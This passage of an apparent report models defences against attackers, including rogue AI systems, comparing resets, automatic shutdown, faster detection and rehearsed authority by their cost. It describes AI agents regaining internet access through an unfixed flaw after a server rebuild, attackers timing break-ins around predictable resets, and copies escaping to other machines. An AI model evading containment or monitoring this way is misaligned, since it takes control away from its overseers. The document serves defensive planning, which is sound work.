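When both sides move at regular intervals and the defender's moves cost less, the attacker's share of control at the game's equilibrium is half the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's, so halving the cost of a reset halves the attacker's share. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that software can rebuild from a clean copy at far lower cost than staff can reinstall a physical one. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to refreshing virtual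 machines and to changing passwords and encryption keys.

Resets protect less well when attacks are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent $168 to compromise AISI's hardest test network, and a rogue AI running on its developer's computers spends none of its own money. If break-ins cost the attacker less than resets cost the defender, the defender controls the resource less than half the time. A reset must also close the attacker's way in. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet less than two days after the company rebuilt its server in July 2026, through a flaw that the rebuild had not fixed.

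An attacker that can see when the last reset happened can also defeat a fixed timetable by breaking in again straight after each one. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can prevent this by resetting at random times, with the same chance of a reset at every moment. But this doubles the average exposure. If resets happen exactly every 24 hours, a break-in at a random time lasts 12 hours on average. If they happen randomly but average one a day, it lasts 24 hours on average, because the expected wait for the next reset doesn't depend on when the last one happened.

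Random timing is particularly dangerous if damage grows exponentially. If damage doubles every six hours without a cap, the mean damage becomes infinite once random resets are more than 8.7 hours apart on average, because enormous damage builds up during the occasional very long gap. Setting a maximum gap between random resets would avoid this, but the attacker could then partly predict the next reset.

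### Comparing the options

The table compares four ways to shorten an attack that defenders notice after 30 hours and contain ten hours later. The calculation assumes that automatic shutdown acts as soon as the alarm sounds. It assumes that rehearsed authority, meaning that the people allowed to order a shutdown have practised doing so, saves three hours of containment time. It also assumes that daily resets remove the attacker completely and keep it from returning.

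| Change | Exposure time | Saving at a constant $1 million an hour | Saving if that rate doubles every 6 hours | Saving if all the harm comes in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time halved | 25 hours | $15 million | $724 million | Nothing |
| Automatic shutdown | 30 hours | $10 million | $602 million | Nothing |
| Rehearsed authority | 37 hours | $3 million | $258 million | Nothing |
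| Daily resets | 12 hours on average | $28 million | $833 million | $0.8 million |
| *Damage with no change* | 40 hours | $40 million | $871 million | $40 million |

Whether damage accrues at a constant rate or grows exponentially, the ranking depends only on how many hours each option removes, so the order could differ for another organisation. The damage curve determines how much it is worth paying for each option. Under exponential growth, rehearsing saves $258 million even though it removes only three hours. The savings also overlap. Halving detection time and adding automatic shutdown together save $830 million, much less than the sum of their separate savings.

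When damage is capped, options that shorten an attack by many hours at once have an advantage. Ending the 72-hour attack with the $1 billion cap a day sooner saved nothing, but daily resets would save about $960 million because they would end the attack long before damage reached the cap.

Automatic shutdown is most useful when most of the damage happens after the alarm. This was true of Knight Capital, whose staff saw the problem early but could not stop it, and it would be true of a very fast AI system whose actions trip alarms. If all the harm comes in the first hour, automatic shutdown helps only if the attack is also detected within minutes. If the harm accumulated steadily over that hour, noticing the attack after six minutes would save $36 million of the $40 million.

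However, every false alarm then causes a real shutdown. In the earlier false-alarm example, suppose automatic shutdown eliminates the ten hours that containment takes but raises the cost of a false alarm from $50,000 to $1 million. The organisation should then make its alarm less sensitive, which adds six hours to the detection delay. Counting false alarms, the organisation saves $1.6 million a year instead of the $4 million that ten hours of faster containment would otherwise save. It is cheaper to let the alarm pause only the suspicious workload and have a person decide on any wider shutdown.

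An organisation can avoid this trade-off by giving its detector better information instead of just making the alarm more sensitive. In the same example, doubling I from 0.5 to 1 cuts the delay from 12.6 hours to 7 and halves the number of false alarms, saving $2.6 million a year. An organisation could achieve this, for example, by monitoring an AI system's reasoning as well as its actions, provided the extra readings help distinguish attacks from normal work.

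Regular resets are the best choice against a quiet attacker that does steady harm for months, because they work even if detection fails. They can also remove the footholds of an attacker that is waiting to strike. They do little against copies that have moved to other people's machines, and they cannot recover stolen data.

Rehearsed authority saves the fewest hours in the table, but it costs little and does not increase false alarms. IBM recommends testing response plans regularly and giving everyone a clear role in a crisis, including non-technical leaders. The three-hour saving is an assumption, so an organisation should time its own exercises. If staff can already reach someone with authority in ten minutes, further practice will not save three hours. If they have to wait until morning, a night-time rota could save more.
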